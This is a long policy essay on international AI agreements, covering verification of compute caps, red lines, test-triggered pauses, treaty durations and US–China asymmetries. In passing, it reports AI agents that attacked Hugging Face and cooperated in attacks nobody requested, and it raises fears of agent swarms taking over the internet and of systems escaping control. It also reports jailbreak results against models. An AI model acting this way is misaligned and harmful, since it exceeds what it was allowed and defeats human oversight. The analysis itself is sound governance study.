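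Military data centres are the hardest case. Inspectors need to know that the army's chips aren't training a bigger model, but not what the army uses its current models for. If governments exempt these sites, each will suspect the other of moving its largest training runs there.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, inspectors closely monitored reactors and enrichment plants but had no comparable access to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman argue that a deal with perfect transparency might have been too dangerous for Iran to accept, since the United States could have used the information to choose targets. That argument is harder to apply to AI. Enriching uranium requires special plants, so monitoring those plants catches most routes to a bomb, but a military data centre can do exactly what a civilian one does, so inspecting only civilian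 sites would miss work moved to military ones.

### Checking chips without seeing models

In their MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) review ways one government could check another's chips. They assume that a cheating government would have plenty of money and skill.

The simplest way to locate chips is for inspectors to visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could begin this immediately. Alternatively, servers around the world could send messages to a chip and use the response times to estimate roughly how far away it is. This wouldn't require visits and might reveal only the chip's general area, but a government could make the chip seem to be somewhere else if it extracted the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers.

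Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips are being used for. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre's operator declare every job its chips have run. Inspectors would verify as many of the jobs as they can, and the operator would then show that too little chip time is left over for a banned training run.

A strict cap on computation requires much more thorough inspection of the same data centre than a looser one. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips can do at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations a month. If inspectors verify 95% of that, the other 5% is 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the data centre could secretly exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ in less than a month. Exceeding a limit of 10²⁶ this way would take more than six years.

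Inspectors could verify a declared job by repeating part of it and comparing the results. They would need the company's code and data, so they would have to do this in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak anything. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order". Coe and Vaynman point out that a neutral monitor could in principle report on compliance and reveal nothing else, but the UN inspections in Iraq showed that a supposedly neutral monitor may not stay neutral.

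Another method restricts what the chips can do, so that inspectors have less to check. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data about how to adjust it, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The company could still run its models, but it couldn't efficiently combine the groups to train a new one. Inspectors would need physical access but wouldn't have to see any code.

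This would work much better for a loose cap than for a strict one. A group of 128 H100s could reach a strict cap of 10²⁴ operations by itself in about three months, but would need almost 25 years to reach a loose cap of 10²⁶.

The most ambitious idea is to put a secure processor beside each chip. It could take snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job without passing on the company's secrets. The scanner at Votkinsk had a similar task, since it had to distinguish two missiles without showing how either worked. If anyone opened the casing, the secure processor could destroy the chip.

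Governments might also want to test each other's models. They would need to confirm that the company hands over the model it really uses, while keeping both the model and the test questions secret. Some Nvidia chips can run code in a sealed environment that hides the model from the tester and the questions from the company. However, a skilled government might break into that environment, and even a secure test can't reveal a danger that nobody knows how to test for.

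| Method | What the host exposes | Readiness, as Scher and Thiergart saw it in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in person | Sites and chip numbers | Could begin immediately |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whatever staff know | Likely to be effective, with strong precedents |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | The layout of the data centre | Minor changes to existing technology |
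| Chips that report their location | General location | Needs more secure chips |
| Repeating declared jobs | Code and data, inside a trusted site | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Secure processor beside each chip | Very little, if it works | Under two years to design and test one version |
| Sealed tests of models | Test results | Simple versions soon, but perhaps not secure against states |

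On that estimate, a team that started work on the secure processor at once could have finished by late 2026. But the MIRI draft, written a year after the estimate, still has members developing tamper-resistant devices and gives inspectors continuous physical access in the meantime. Scher and colleagues think robust checks probably require that access at first. In 2026, it is safest to assume that governments could count chips, interview staff and perhaps slow down connections, but couldn't yet rely on sealed devices to catch a state determined to cheat.

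Scher and Thiergart are hopeful because access can often substitute for missing verification technology. That asks more of rivals, though, because they have to let inspectors see more if they want an agreement soon. They could wait for devices that reveal less, but the AI they are worried about would keep improving in the meantime.

The devices would also have to keep up with how companies build models. Scher and Thiergart focus on the large initial training run, but say that governments may later need to monitor post-training and the everyday use of models too. Post-training has grown a great deal since they wrote. Companies can also spread a training run over many smaller sites, so inspectors might have to visit data centres with only a few thousand chips.

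### Plan A's open research

Plan A asks for much more disclosure than these schemes. In Gan's summary, both sides declare their computing power during the plan's long pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and all training takes place in audited clusters. Research also becomes transparent, although a compute cap doesn't strictly require this.

The best reason to include research is that better training methods weaken a cap, and inspectors who only watch chips won't notice them. If both countries' researchers work in the open, each side can learn of such a method early and ask for a lower cap. Each could also use the other's safety research. Openness might also make data centre inspections less sensitive, because inspectors would have fewer secret methods to steal.

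But open research would help the country that is behind more than the one that is ahead. In the simplest version of Gan's model, if the leader stops, doubling the speed of copying would cut the time a follower needs to catch up from 12 months to about eight. The leader would then have a third less time to respond to cheating. That calculation leaves out the better chance of detecting cheating early, which might outweigh the lost months.

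Researchers in countries outside the agreement could use the published methods too, and neither government could take them back if the deal collapsed.

Narrower schemes avoid most of these problems. A rival learns how much computing a country has done but not how to build its models, so each side keeps most of its secrets even if the agreement fails. However, if one side makes the monitoring devices, the other has to be able to trust them. The United States supplied the scanner for Votkinsk and had to explain to Soviet experts how it worked. Chinese officials would want at least as much reassurance about an American processor attached to every chip in their data centres.

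The narrower schemes look better for a compute cap that lasts two or three years, because new methods have less time to undermine it. A halt that lasts a decade probably needs some access to research, though this could fall well short of publishing everything. As in managed access, a laboratory could give inspectors a list of its projects and let them interview a random sample of staff, while withholding details unrelated to the agreement. A laboratory determined to hide a small project might still succeed.

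## What narrower scopes have been proposed?

A halt binds every developer from the first day, regardless of what its models can do. Most narrower proposals attach a condition. Some would ban only specified uses of AI. Others would stop development only after an alarming test result, or limit it for a few years and then reconsider.

### Red lines

Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. They want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a list of things too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. More than 300 prominent people, including OpenAI's chief scientist, have signed it, as have the Chinese developer Z.ai and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

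The organisers give examples but endorse none of them, leaving the wording to scientists and diplomats. Some examples would ban uses of AI, such as letting a system decide to launch nuclear weapons or using one to kill people without meaningful human control. Others would limit what a system can do. Developers could not release models that help people build weapons of mass destruction, or build models that people could not switch off immediately if they lost control of them.

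A ban on uses always applies, so it needs no trigger, and it leaves companies free to train any model. Investigators can usually check compliance only after someone has broken the ban. The organisers call red lines the lowest common denominator on which states can agree. The United States and China do agree on the red line for nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024. But in February 2026 neither country would sign even non-binding principles on human responsibility for AI weapons, so states may not accept every red line on the list.

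Bans on specific behaviours can restrict AI development much more than they appear to. One example would prohibit systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". If this covers every system with the ability, developers would have to stop before any model became good at AI research, which would come close to halting development. If it covers only systems that act without permission, a company could comply by giving permission. Diplomats could agree on the wording and still disagree about which interpretation they had accepted.

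The organisers report that the same six subjects came up in all six workshops, among them biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This is encouraging but weak evidence of wider agreement. People who attend a workshop on red lines probably favour them already, and the governments that the organisers list as taking part do not include the United States or China. It is also easier to agree that there should be a red line on cyberattacks than to agree on what it should prohibit.

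The deadline is also less demanding than it sounds. By the end of 2026, the organisers suggest either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing ministers launching them. The bans would come later, as would the international body that the organisers want to check models, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

### Pauses triggered by test results

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme for frontier AI developers based on tests for dangerous capabilities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes it as one of several proposals in which test results determine whether a company may develop a model further or release it. The capabilities might include deceiving people, carrying out cyberattacks, acquiring weapons or spreading copies of itself.

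A pause of this kind could attract a state that would refuse a halt. State B from the earlier example refuses a full halt because it would lose 15 units and expects to gain only 5. If development stops only when perfect tests find a real danger, B sees a 5% chance of having to stop, so it expects to lose 0.75 units and still gain 5. State A, which puts the risk at 20%, expects to lose 3 and gain 20. Both states sign, although they disagree about the danger as much as before.

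Real tests make mistakes. If they miss a real danger one time in ten, B will sign as long as they raise a false alarm less than about 27% of the time when there is no danger. Above that rate, B expects so many needless pauses that it would rather stay out.

Nobody knows the true error rates for frontier AI. Scholefield and colleagues describe model testing as an immature science. A small change in a question's wording can change the result considerably, and testers can't anticipate every harmful ability. The British government's testing institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

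High scores are also harder to interpret than low ones. Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that can't answer biology questions is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that can may not help much either. He suggests designing tests that would persuade a sceptical policymaker, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with a model's help. A rival that would lose by pausing might accept such a trial, but it would take much longer than a set of exam questions and would begin only after the model existed.

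Scher and colleagues want to stop before that point. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on a "Compute Pause Button", proposes doing so by blocking training runs above a critical size. Governments can know the size of a run before it starts, but size is only a rough guide to danger.

If only the company with a worrying test result has to pause, its competitors will overtake it, which gives it a reason to test less rigorously. Requiring every company to pause would weaken that incentive. But American models are seven or eight months ahead of Chinese ones and would usually trigger the pause first, so Beijing would usually have to stop Chinese companies because of what an American model could do, while they were still behind.

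### The conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty, with the United States and China among its members, that would include a test-based pause. The treaty would exempt training runs below a computation threshold and require three kinds of audit for larger ones.

- AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test models, would examine the model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings.
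- Auditors would check the developer's security, since a thief who copied a model could strip out its safeguards.
- They would also check how the developer manages risk, including whether its staff take safety seriously.

If an institute found the risk unacceptable, its government would have to make the developer pause. Cloud companies would report how much computation their customers used, governments would track chip sales, and inspectors could visit data centres. Ideally, the treaty would also cover military projects.

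How much the proposal demands depends partly on the threshold, which the safety institutes would choose. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Sixteen H100 chips could finish a training run at the lowest threshold in less than a day, but would need about 20 years for one at the highest.

Scholefield and colleagues also leave unclear who has to prove what. They write that institutes should be convinced a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but also that governments should pause development if institutes determine that it does. If the evidence about a model is unclear, it fails the first standard but passes the second. Tests can't yet certify safety, so many frontier models would probably be in this position. The treaty would work much like a halt above the threshold under the first standard, but might rarely stop anyone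 under the second.

Two rivals would probably interpret it differently, because each would judge its own companies. Institutes may be able to do the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own country, so they would probably need to accept one another's results. The United States, for example, would have to trust China's test results for Chinese models. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, but five organisations together did similar work.

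### Risk ceilings

A regulator can also set the highest acceptable chance of disaster and require companies to show that their risk is below it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal for new reactors is a chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. A hundred reactors at exactly that level would average one such accident a century.

For AI, a developer would submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a model's risk is below the ceiling. Scholefield and colleagues review a proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others for two ceilings. Only an international laboratory could develop models above the "tolerable" level, and nobody could develop models above the "unacceptable" level until adequate safety methods existed.

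Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk because they know a lot about how reactors fail, but nobody knows as much about how AI systems more capable than today's would fail. Two honest assessors could therefore give risk estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred. For now, safety cases mostly rely on tests showing that a model lacks some dangerous ability, so the problem of testing applies to them too.

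The AI Futures Project's Plan A would cap AI ability at the level of the best human experts. Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" to allow outside assessment. This would give rivals access to the companies' methods but not to their finished models.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's writers, explains that the group cares less about how long a slowdown lasts than about how much effort goes into safety during it. If companies spend 5% of their effort on safety during a two-year slowdown, that equals 1.2 months of their full effort, while 30% during a one-year slowdown equals 3.6 months. A short limit with strict conditions may therefore do more good than a long one with none, and a government that dislikes long commitments might prefer it.

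Plan A would also let the number of chips keep growing. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, describes a cap that lets production of chips and robots quadruple every year. In Gan's model, cooperation ends before month 19 at about that rate of growth. Plan A relies partly on each government being able to destroy the other's chips if the deal collapses, and the reviewer had trouble analysing how well that would work.

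The review discusses researcher Tom Davidson's warning that a race begun after years of chip growth would be faster and more dangerous than one begun today. The reviewer replies that people would by then know more about making AI safe, which would reduce the danger. Which effect is larger depends on how much the safety research achieves, which nobody can know in advance.

The AI Futures Project considers a near-complete pause of unspecified length the most promising alternative to its plan. The reviewer thinks such a pause would be less stable, because it would slow economic growth much more, and that it would increase the risk from secret projects. But with a ceiling, someone must decide when a model has reached it, and a company with a very profitable model just above the ceiling would have a strong incentive to argue that it was just below. Another commentary, *AI 2040: Is it Actually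 a Deal?*, criticizes the plan for containing no decision procedures.

### A staged route to a halt

Appendix C of the MIRI draft describes how the United States and China might gradually reach a halt. Scher and colleagues call it a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

| Stage | What the two governments do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Start tracking chips and publish limited figures |
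| 2 | Set up secure channels. Once a year, tell each other in confidence what their most important AI systems can do and where their data centres are. Give notice of large training runs |
| 3 | Negotiate the limits on training, chips and research, and test ways of checking how chips are used |
| 4 | Put the full agreement into effect |
| 5 | Work on making superintelligence safe |
| 6 | Build it, using what they have learned |

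The yearly disclosures in stage 2 would leave out model weights and algorithms, so a rival would learn what a system does but not how to copy it. Each government could also compare the other's disclosures with what its spies report, and decide how far to trust the other before making larger concessions.

Training would continue without a binding limit until stage 4. The appendix gives no dates for the stages and no test for moving from one to the next, so two governments could stay in stage 2 indefinitely and say they were on the way to a halt. Events also don't have to follow the appendix's order. The incident channel of September 2026 looks like a stage 2 measure, but it came without the stage 1 promise on cyberattacks.

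### How long a limit lasts

A five-year cap and a permanent cap forbid the same training runs at first, but only the permanent cap still forbids them after five years, so an agreement's duration is part of its scope.

Finke surveyed how arms and environmental treaties end. None of the treaties he surveyed sets criteria for ending the treaty altogether, such as having achieved its purpose. They mostly set rules for members that want to withdraw. The table also includes the terms of the MIRI draft, and the terms of the Chemical Weapons Convention as Scher and colleagues describe them.

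| Agreement | Duration | Notice before leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least about 14 years | 2 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months |
| START (US and Soviet nuclear weapons), 1991 | 15 years, then possible extensions of 5 | 6 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Unlimited | 90 days |
| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | No fixed end | 1 year, after the first 3 years |
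| Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 | Unlimited | 12 months |
| MIRI draft | Unlimited | 12 months |
| Finke's recommendation | 5 years, then a possible extension of 2 | 4 months |

Most people who propose a limit on AI want development to resume once it is safe, so they need criteria for deciding when that is. A ban on biological weapons doesn't need such criteria because it is meant to be permanent. Finke calls a condition for raising a compute cap a "relaxation condition" and finds a problem with every candidate.

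The parties could lift the cap after a year without serious AI accidents. But accidents with current models are weak evidence about future ones, and anyone who wanted to keep the cap could stage one. They could ask a council of experts, though governments might not accept its view of the risk. They could require a model that nobody can trick into producing harmful output. But in one study that Finke cites, paid testers spent 3,000 hours on a system and none of them broke it on all ten test cases. When the developers opened it to the public, several people broke it on all ten within five days. Or the parties could let the cap expire on a fixed date, but companies that expected this would spend the last months getting ready to race.

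Finke therefore recommends putting off the choice. A compute cap would take effect at once and last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, which would need the parties' approval. The conditions would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties couldn't agree, they could extend the cap by two years or let the agreement end. He takes the idea from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Its members went without limits in the meantime, but he thinks AI moves too fast for that.

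The default when the parties disagree may matter more than how many years the limits last. Under Finke's terms, the limits end unless the parties reach some agreement, so the government keenest to resume development can end them by refusing every proposal. Under the MIRI draft, the limits continue unless the governing council unanimously changes them, so the most cautious government can block any relaxation. A state that doubts the danger would much rather sign Finke's version, while a state that fears it most would worry that five years of restraint might end in a race because its rival refused to agree.

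### Why four months?

Finke's agreement would let a member leave early, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events made this necessary. Finke bases the notice period on how quickly a country outside the agreement could catch up. Suppose a country that has been far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. It will be roughly level with the members when the data centre is finished, and they need to be free of the cap by then, so the notice period should be no longer than the shortest time the data centre could take to build.

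Finke cites Epoch AI data showing that the fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt data centre takes 12 months, but that one company completed a frontier facility in about four. He uses the four-month figure to be safe. Roughly 70% of 86 international agreements in a study by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau require more than four months' notice.

The calculation assumes that members can't reliably foresee or prevent the outsider's progress, and that the cap is about as high as one American data centre's share of a frontier training run. Under a much lower cap, like the one in the MIRI draft, an outsider could use a smaller building or one it already had, and by Finke's reasoning four months would be too long. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. He thinks such clauses have caused trouble elsewhere. North Korea used the one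 in the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't recognise its withdrawal.

Scher and colleagues chose 12 months for a different reason, to give inspectors time to remove or disable the departing country's chips. Under Finke's terms, a country would keep its chips and could start a large training run as soon as the notice expired. That makes the agreement easier to sign, because a country could realistically leave, but each side must also be ready for the other to do so.

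### The options compared

| Option | What it forbids | What triggers it | What others must check | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines on uses | Named uses, such as AI control of nuclear launches | Nothing, it always applies | Who used AI, and for what | Everything that comes from building better models |
| Red lines on behaviours | Models with named abilities | A model shows the ability | What models can do | Abilities that nobody listed or can test for |
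| Test-triggered pause | Further development or release | A dangerous test result | Whether companies tested properly and stopped | Dangers that tests miss or find too late |
| Conditional treaty | Large training runs that fail an audit | Size of the run, then a finding of unacceptable risk | Chips, large runs and the audits themselves | Lenient audits, and dangerous models below the threshold |
| Plan A's ceiling | Systems beyond the best human experts | Models reach that level | Research, chips and data centres | Dangerous systems below the ceiling, and a faster race if the deal fails |
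| Staged route | Some cyberattacks at first, all large training runs in the end | Agreement to move to the next stage | Declarations, then chips and research | Nearly all of it until stage 4 |
| Finke's fixed-term cap | Training runs above the cap | Nothing, it applies for five years | Chips and what they compute | Better methods under the cap, and a rush when it ends |

### Do small agreements get in the way of large ones?

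Scher and colleagues reject the alternatives to a halt, including government licensing and a joint international project, because nobody, including a regulator, knows how to make a superintelligence safe. If they are right, a treaty on red lines could do harm even if every state complied with it. Diplomats would spend years on the text, leaders would announce that they had dealt with AI, and companies would keep working towards superintelligence.

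The partial test ban gives this worry some support, because it reduced fallout and, with it, public pressure for a full ban. An AI agreement that stopped only the most visible harms might have the same effect. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that people respond more to concrete harm than to warnings, which is why they want companies to be required to report incidents. By that reasoning, an agreement that makes accidents public should build support for stronger limits, while one that merely reassures people could weaken that support.

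The usual reply is that institutions built for small tasks make larger ones possible. The familiar example is the Montreal Protocol, which its members tightened within a few years. Another is the IAEA, whose statute governments approved in 1956. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave it a much bigger job, but mainly that of inspecting countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union kept theirs, and the agency never gained the power to disarm either country.

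A small agreement is most useful if it creates what a larger one needs. A halt would need a register of chips, trained inspectors and proven ways to check how chips are being used. The conditional treaty would create most of these, and governments could turn it into something close to a halt by lowering the threshold and refusing approvals. Test-triggered pauses would produce skilled testers but no way of finding hidden chips, and a ban on AI systems that pretend to be human, another of the suggested red lines, would produce neither.

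Scher and colleagues accept part of this reply. They urge governments to start now on hotlines, chip tracking, verification trials and the exchange of data centre locations, but they object to stopping at these measures.

Small agreements are also unlikely to divert effort from a halt. Neither Washington nor Beijing has shown any sign of wanting to negotiate a halt, so the talks on an incident channel probably displaced nothing. The objection would be stronger if one of them were ready to discuss a halt and the other offered a channel instead.

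Delay is a more serious problem because, Scher and colleagues warn, it lets chips spread and research accelerate until no inspection could be reliable. Twelve years passed between the IAEA's statute and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If AI institutions developed at the same pace, a process begun in 2026 would reach the larger agreement in 2038, eight years after the date the AI Futures Project gives for superintelligence if the two governments don't act.

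José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, suggest that governments keep a broad first treaty from stalling by listing the later agreements in its text, with dates for negotiating them. This would also fit the staged route and would require little of either government at the start, though nothing would prevent them from missing the dates.

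## How can obligations be made reciprocal between unequal rivals?

Most of these agreements would set the same rule for every member. Because the United States is ahead of China in AI, the same rule could restrict one country much more than the other.

### Equal rules, unequal results

Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower. We can measure each country's ability in points, with the follower starting at 0, the leader at 6, and each normally gaining one point a month. (The numbers are invented, and the example ignores copying.) They are considering three rules, each lasting a year. Under a freeze, neither advances. Under a common ceiling, each may advance until it reaches 12 points. Under a proportional slowdown, both advance at half speed.

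| Rule | Leader after a year | Follower after a year | Gap | Leader gives up | Follower gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 18 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Freeze | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Common ceiling | 12 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Half speed | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A freeze preserves the leader's advantage, while a common ceiling erases it. The ceiling and a half-speed limit may be about equally safe, since both keep the most capable system at 12 points, but the leader will argue for the half-speed limit and the follower for the ceiling.

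The MIRI draft is close to a freeze. Plan A sets a common ceiling by pausing development for five years at the level of the best human experts. If Chinese models reached that level during the pause, the American lead would be gone when development restarted.

A ceiling also makes the two sides disagree about how long the agreement should last. In the example, the leader reaches the ceiling after six months and then loses a month of its lead every month, so it would like the agreement to end at month six. The follower would like it to continue at least until month 12, when it catches up.

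Diplomats could describe three different limits on computing power as equal cuts, and each would affect the American lead differently. Without copying, the 16-to-1 American advantage in computing power that ChinaTalk cites would give the United States a lead of about 13 months. If ability rises by the same amount each time computing power doubles, each doubling is worth a little over three months. Halving both countries' computing power would leave the ratio at 16 and the lead at 13 months. Limiting both to China's present level would eventually remove the lead. If each gave up an amount equal to half of China's computing power, the ratio would rise to 31 and the lead to about 16 months.

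Negotiators could also give the two countries different ceilings. If the leader had to stop at 12 points and the follower at 9, the leader would give up six points and the follower three, and the leader would keep half its lead. The naval powers agreed to similarly unequal limits in 1922, but a Chinese government would find it hard to sign an agreement that put it in second place.

### Slowing down as far as the lead allows

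A leader can also slow down without an agreement, as long as it speeds up again before the follower overtakes it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, based a proposal on this idea in September 2026.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalled that he had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, because models were then too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had cooperated in attacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm of that kind could take over the internet. If slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two, he thought they could greatly reduce the danger.

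His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that others could verify the companies' promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law got in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that none of this meant halting training or sacrificing the American lead.

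The lead also determines how far the democracies can slow down. As Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, describes the rule, they can slow only by the amount that they are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If s is the leader's speed as a fraction of normal, and the follower carries on at full speed:

time until the follower catches up = lead / (1 − s)

With a six-month lead, the leader could stop for six months, run at half speed for a year, or run at three-quarters speed for two years.

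Amodei therefore wanted a longer lead. He urged Washington to deny China powerful chips and the machines that make them, stop smugglers, and keep Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) adds that he wanted companies to guard model weights better and expected such measures to widen the lead over three to five years. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimated that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on copying might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. By the formula, American companies could then run at half speed for two to four years.

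They may have more room than the formula implies, because Chinese developers copy American models. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese developers would wait about six months longer for something new to copy. ChinaTalk therefore expects such delays to leave the true gap about the same or even widen it. It expects limits on American companies' computing power to use up much of the lead, but probably not all of it.

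Kumari reports that Amodei listed possible deals with China from narrow to broad: bans on certain dangerous uses, tests for acute risks, a global standards body, and perhaps limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He thought a broad slowdown would be much harder, because each side could gain so much by defecting. Any deal would need either strong verification or a scope small enough that a breach would not give either side a decisive military advantage.

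In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, Amodei (2026) again called for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also rejected stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

### Beijing's reply

A Global Times editorial published the day after the September essay appeared called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that was "packed with containment provisions targeting China", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* adds that the newspaper accused Amodei of trying to exclude China from global AI governance. Global Times also argued that leaving China out would increase the "risks of loss of control" over AI.

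On 14 September a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about the essay. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance". NDTV Profit reports that the ministry also called on countries to promote AI openly and inclusively. In the remarks that NDTV Profit and ABC News quote, the ministry neither accepts nor rejects a slower pace, though NDTV Profit presents the reply as a rejection of calls to slow down.

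According to Stan, the commerce ministry more bluntly called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology policy observer, objected in Global Times that Amodei admitted he would need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead over it.

These replies suggest that Beijing objected more to the plan's one-sidedness than to its scale. They criticize chip controls, exclusion and American dominance, but not the severity of a slowdown. Amodei's plan also required fairly little of China, which would join only at the last step.

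The earlier example helps to show that whether a restriction is one-sided doesn't depend only on how much the follower gives up. Suppose the leader chooses to drop to half speed, and its chip controls force the follower down to half speed too. After a year they are at 12 and 6, and the follower has given up the same six points as under a negotiated slowdown. But nobody has asked for its consent, and it can't get the controls lifted by cooperating. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that the obvious question for Beijing was what cooperation would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power.

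Still, the replies are weaker evidence than they seem. A government that didn't want to slow down would probably complain about unfairness because that sounds better than admitting it. Beijing was also responding to a company head, not turning down an American offer, and it had other grievances that week, including a recent accusation by American security agencies that Chinese developers were engaged in "aggressive, malicious" copying of American models.

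Within two weeks of the essay, Beijing agreed to the AI dialogue and incident channel while the chip controls were still in place. The controls evidently don't stop China from signing a small agreement, but they might well stop it from signing a compute cap, which would burden Chinese companies much more. To find out, Washington would have to offer the same cap with and without the controls, and there is no public sign that it has offered either.

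President Trump disliked the call for a slowdown for a different reason. He called such efforts part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an updated version of the same Associated Press report. Each government objected to the part of the plan that would restrict its own developers.

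### The case for keeping the lead

Anthropic sets out the American security case. Authoritarian rulers have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and AI could remove that limit. The Chinese military already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Armed forces could start using a new targeting or hacking ability within weeks. Anthropic's example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

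Anthropic also argues that an American lead makes AI safer, because in a close race companies would feel more pressure to release models without careful testing and governments would be reluctant to regulate. Only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic concludes that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

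Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it competes with Chinese models, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in Global Times. But according to Amodei, Treasury Secretary Bessent shares the company's worry about a Chinese lead.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a lead in models would bring military domination. Drones also require minerals, factories, engineers and supply chains, and China may be stronger in some of these. He also thinks a very large lead could itself be dangerous, citing a 2025 FP Analytics report that warned that if Beijing thought American companies were about to build human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt their work before the advantage became permanent. *Against racing to AGI* likewise questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers, and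 argues that racing would make nuclear war more likely.

A big lead can help negotiations by giving the leader more time to respond if the follower cheats, and a pause in Gan's model depends on that time. But in the same model, a pause ends sooner when the leader is more confident of winning a race. A confident leader also has less reason to offer good terms.

### Chips as a bargaining issue

Chhabra (2025), who testified to the US Senate for Anthropic, called chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up. If so, they are probably also the most valuable thing the US could offer China. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. By that estimate, selling China 4% of Nvidia's 2026 output would supply as much computing power as Huawei produces that year.

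Washington has recently done the opposite. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet, it tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. Analysts told the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), that the new curbs would test a fragile détente. Xi met Trump anyway, and The Straits Times suggested that he saw Trump as his best hope of containing the dispute over chips. As in September, the two reached a modest understanding despite the controls.

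As part of a larger deal, Washington could relax its chip export controls in return for a verified limit on training. Chinese companies would get more chips to serve their customers, and inspectors would check that the companies weren't using them to train bigger models. Washington couldn't take the chips back, but it could release them in small batches and stop if China broke the deal. MIRI points out that AI chips wear out and become obsolete, so a country's stock would shrink if it lost its supplier.

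Beijing would have the opposite worry, that Washington might stop the sales over an unrelated dispute. Chinese companies that had come to rely on American chips would then be worse off than if they had kept buying from Huawei. Lee says each country wants to prevent the other from gaining that kind of leverage.

Removing chip export controls altogether could make a halt easier to agree on, but it could also make the agreement harder to maintain. In Gan's model, no agreement could start if the follower had as much computing power as the leader, because a follower that cheated would catch up too quickly. Partly relaxing the controls seems more sensible, so that China gets enough chips to make the deal attractive but not enough to close the gap in a few months.

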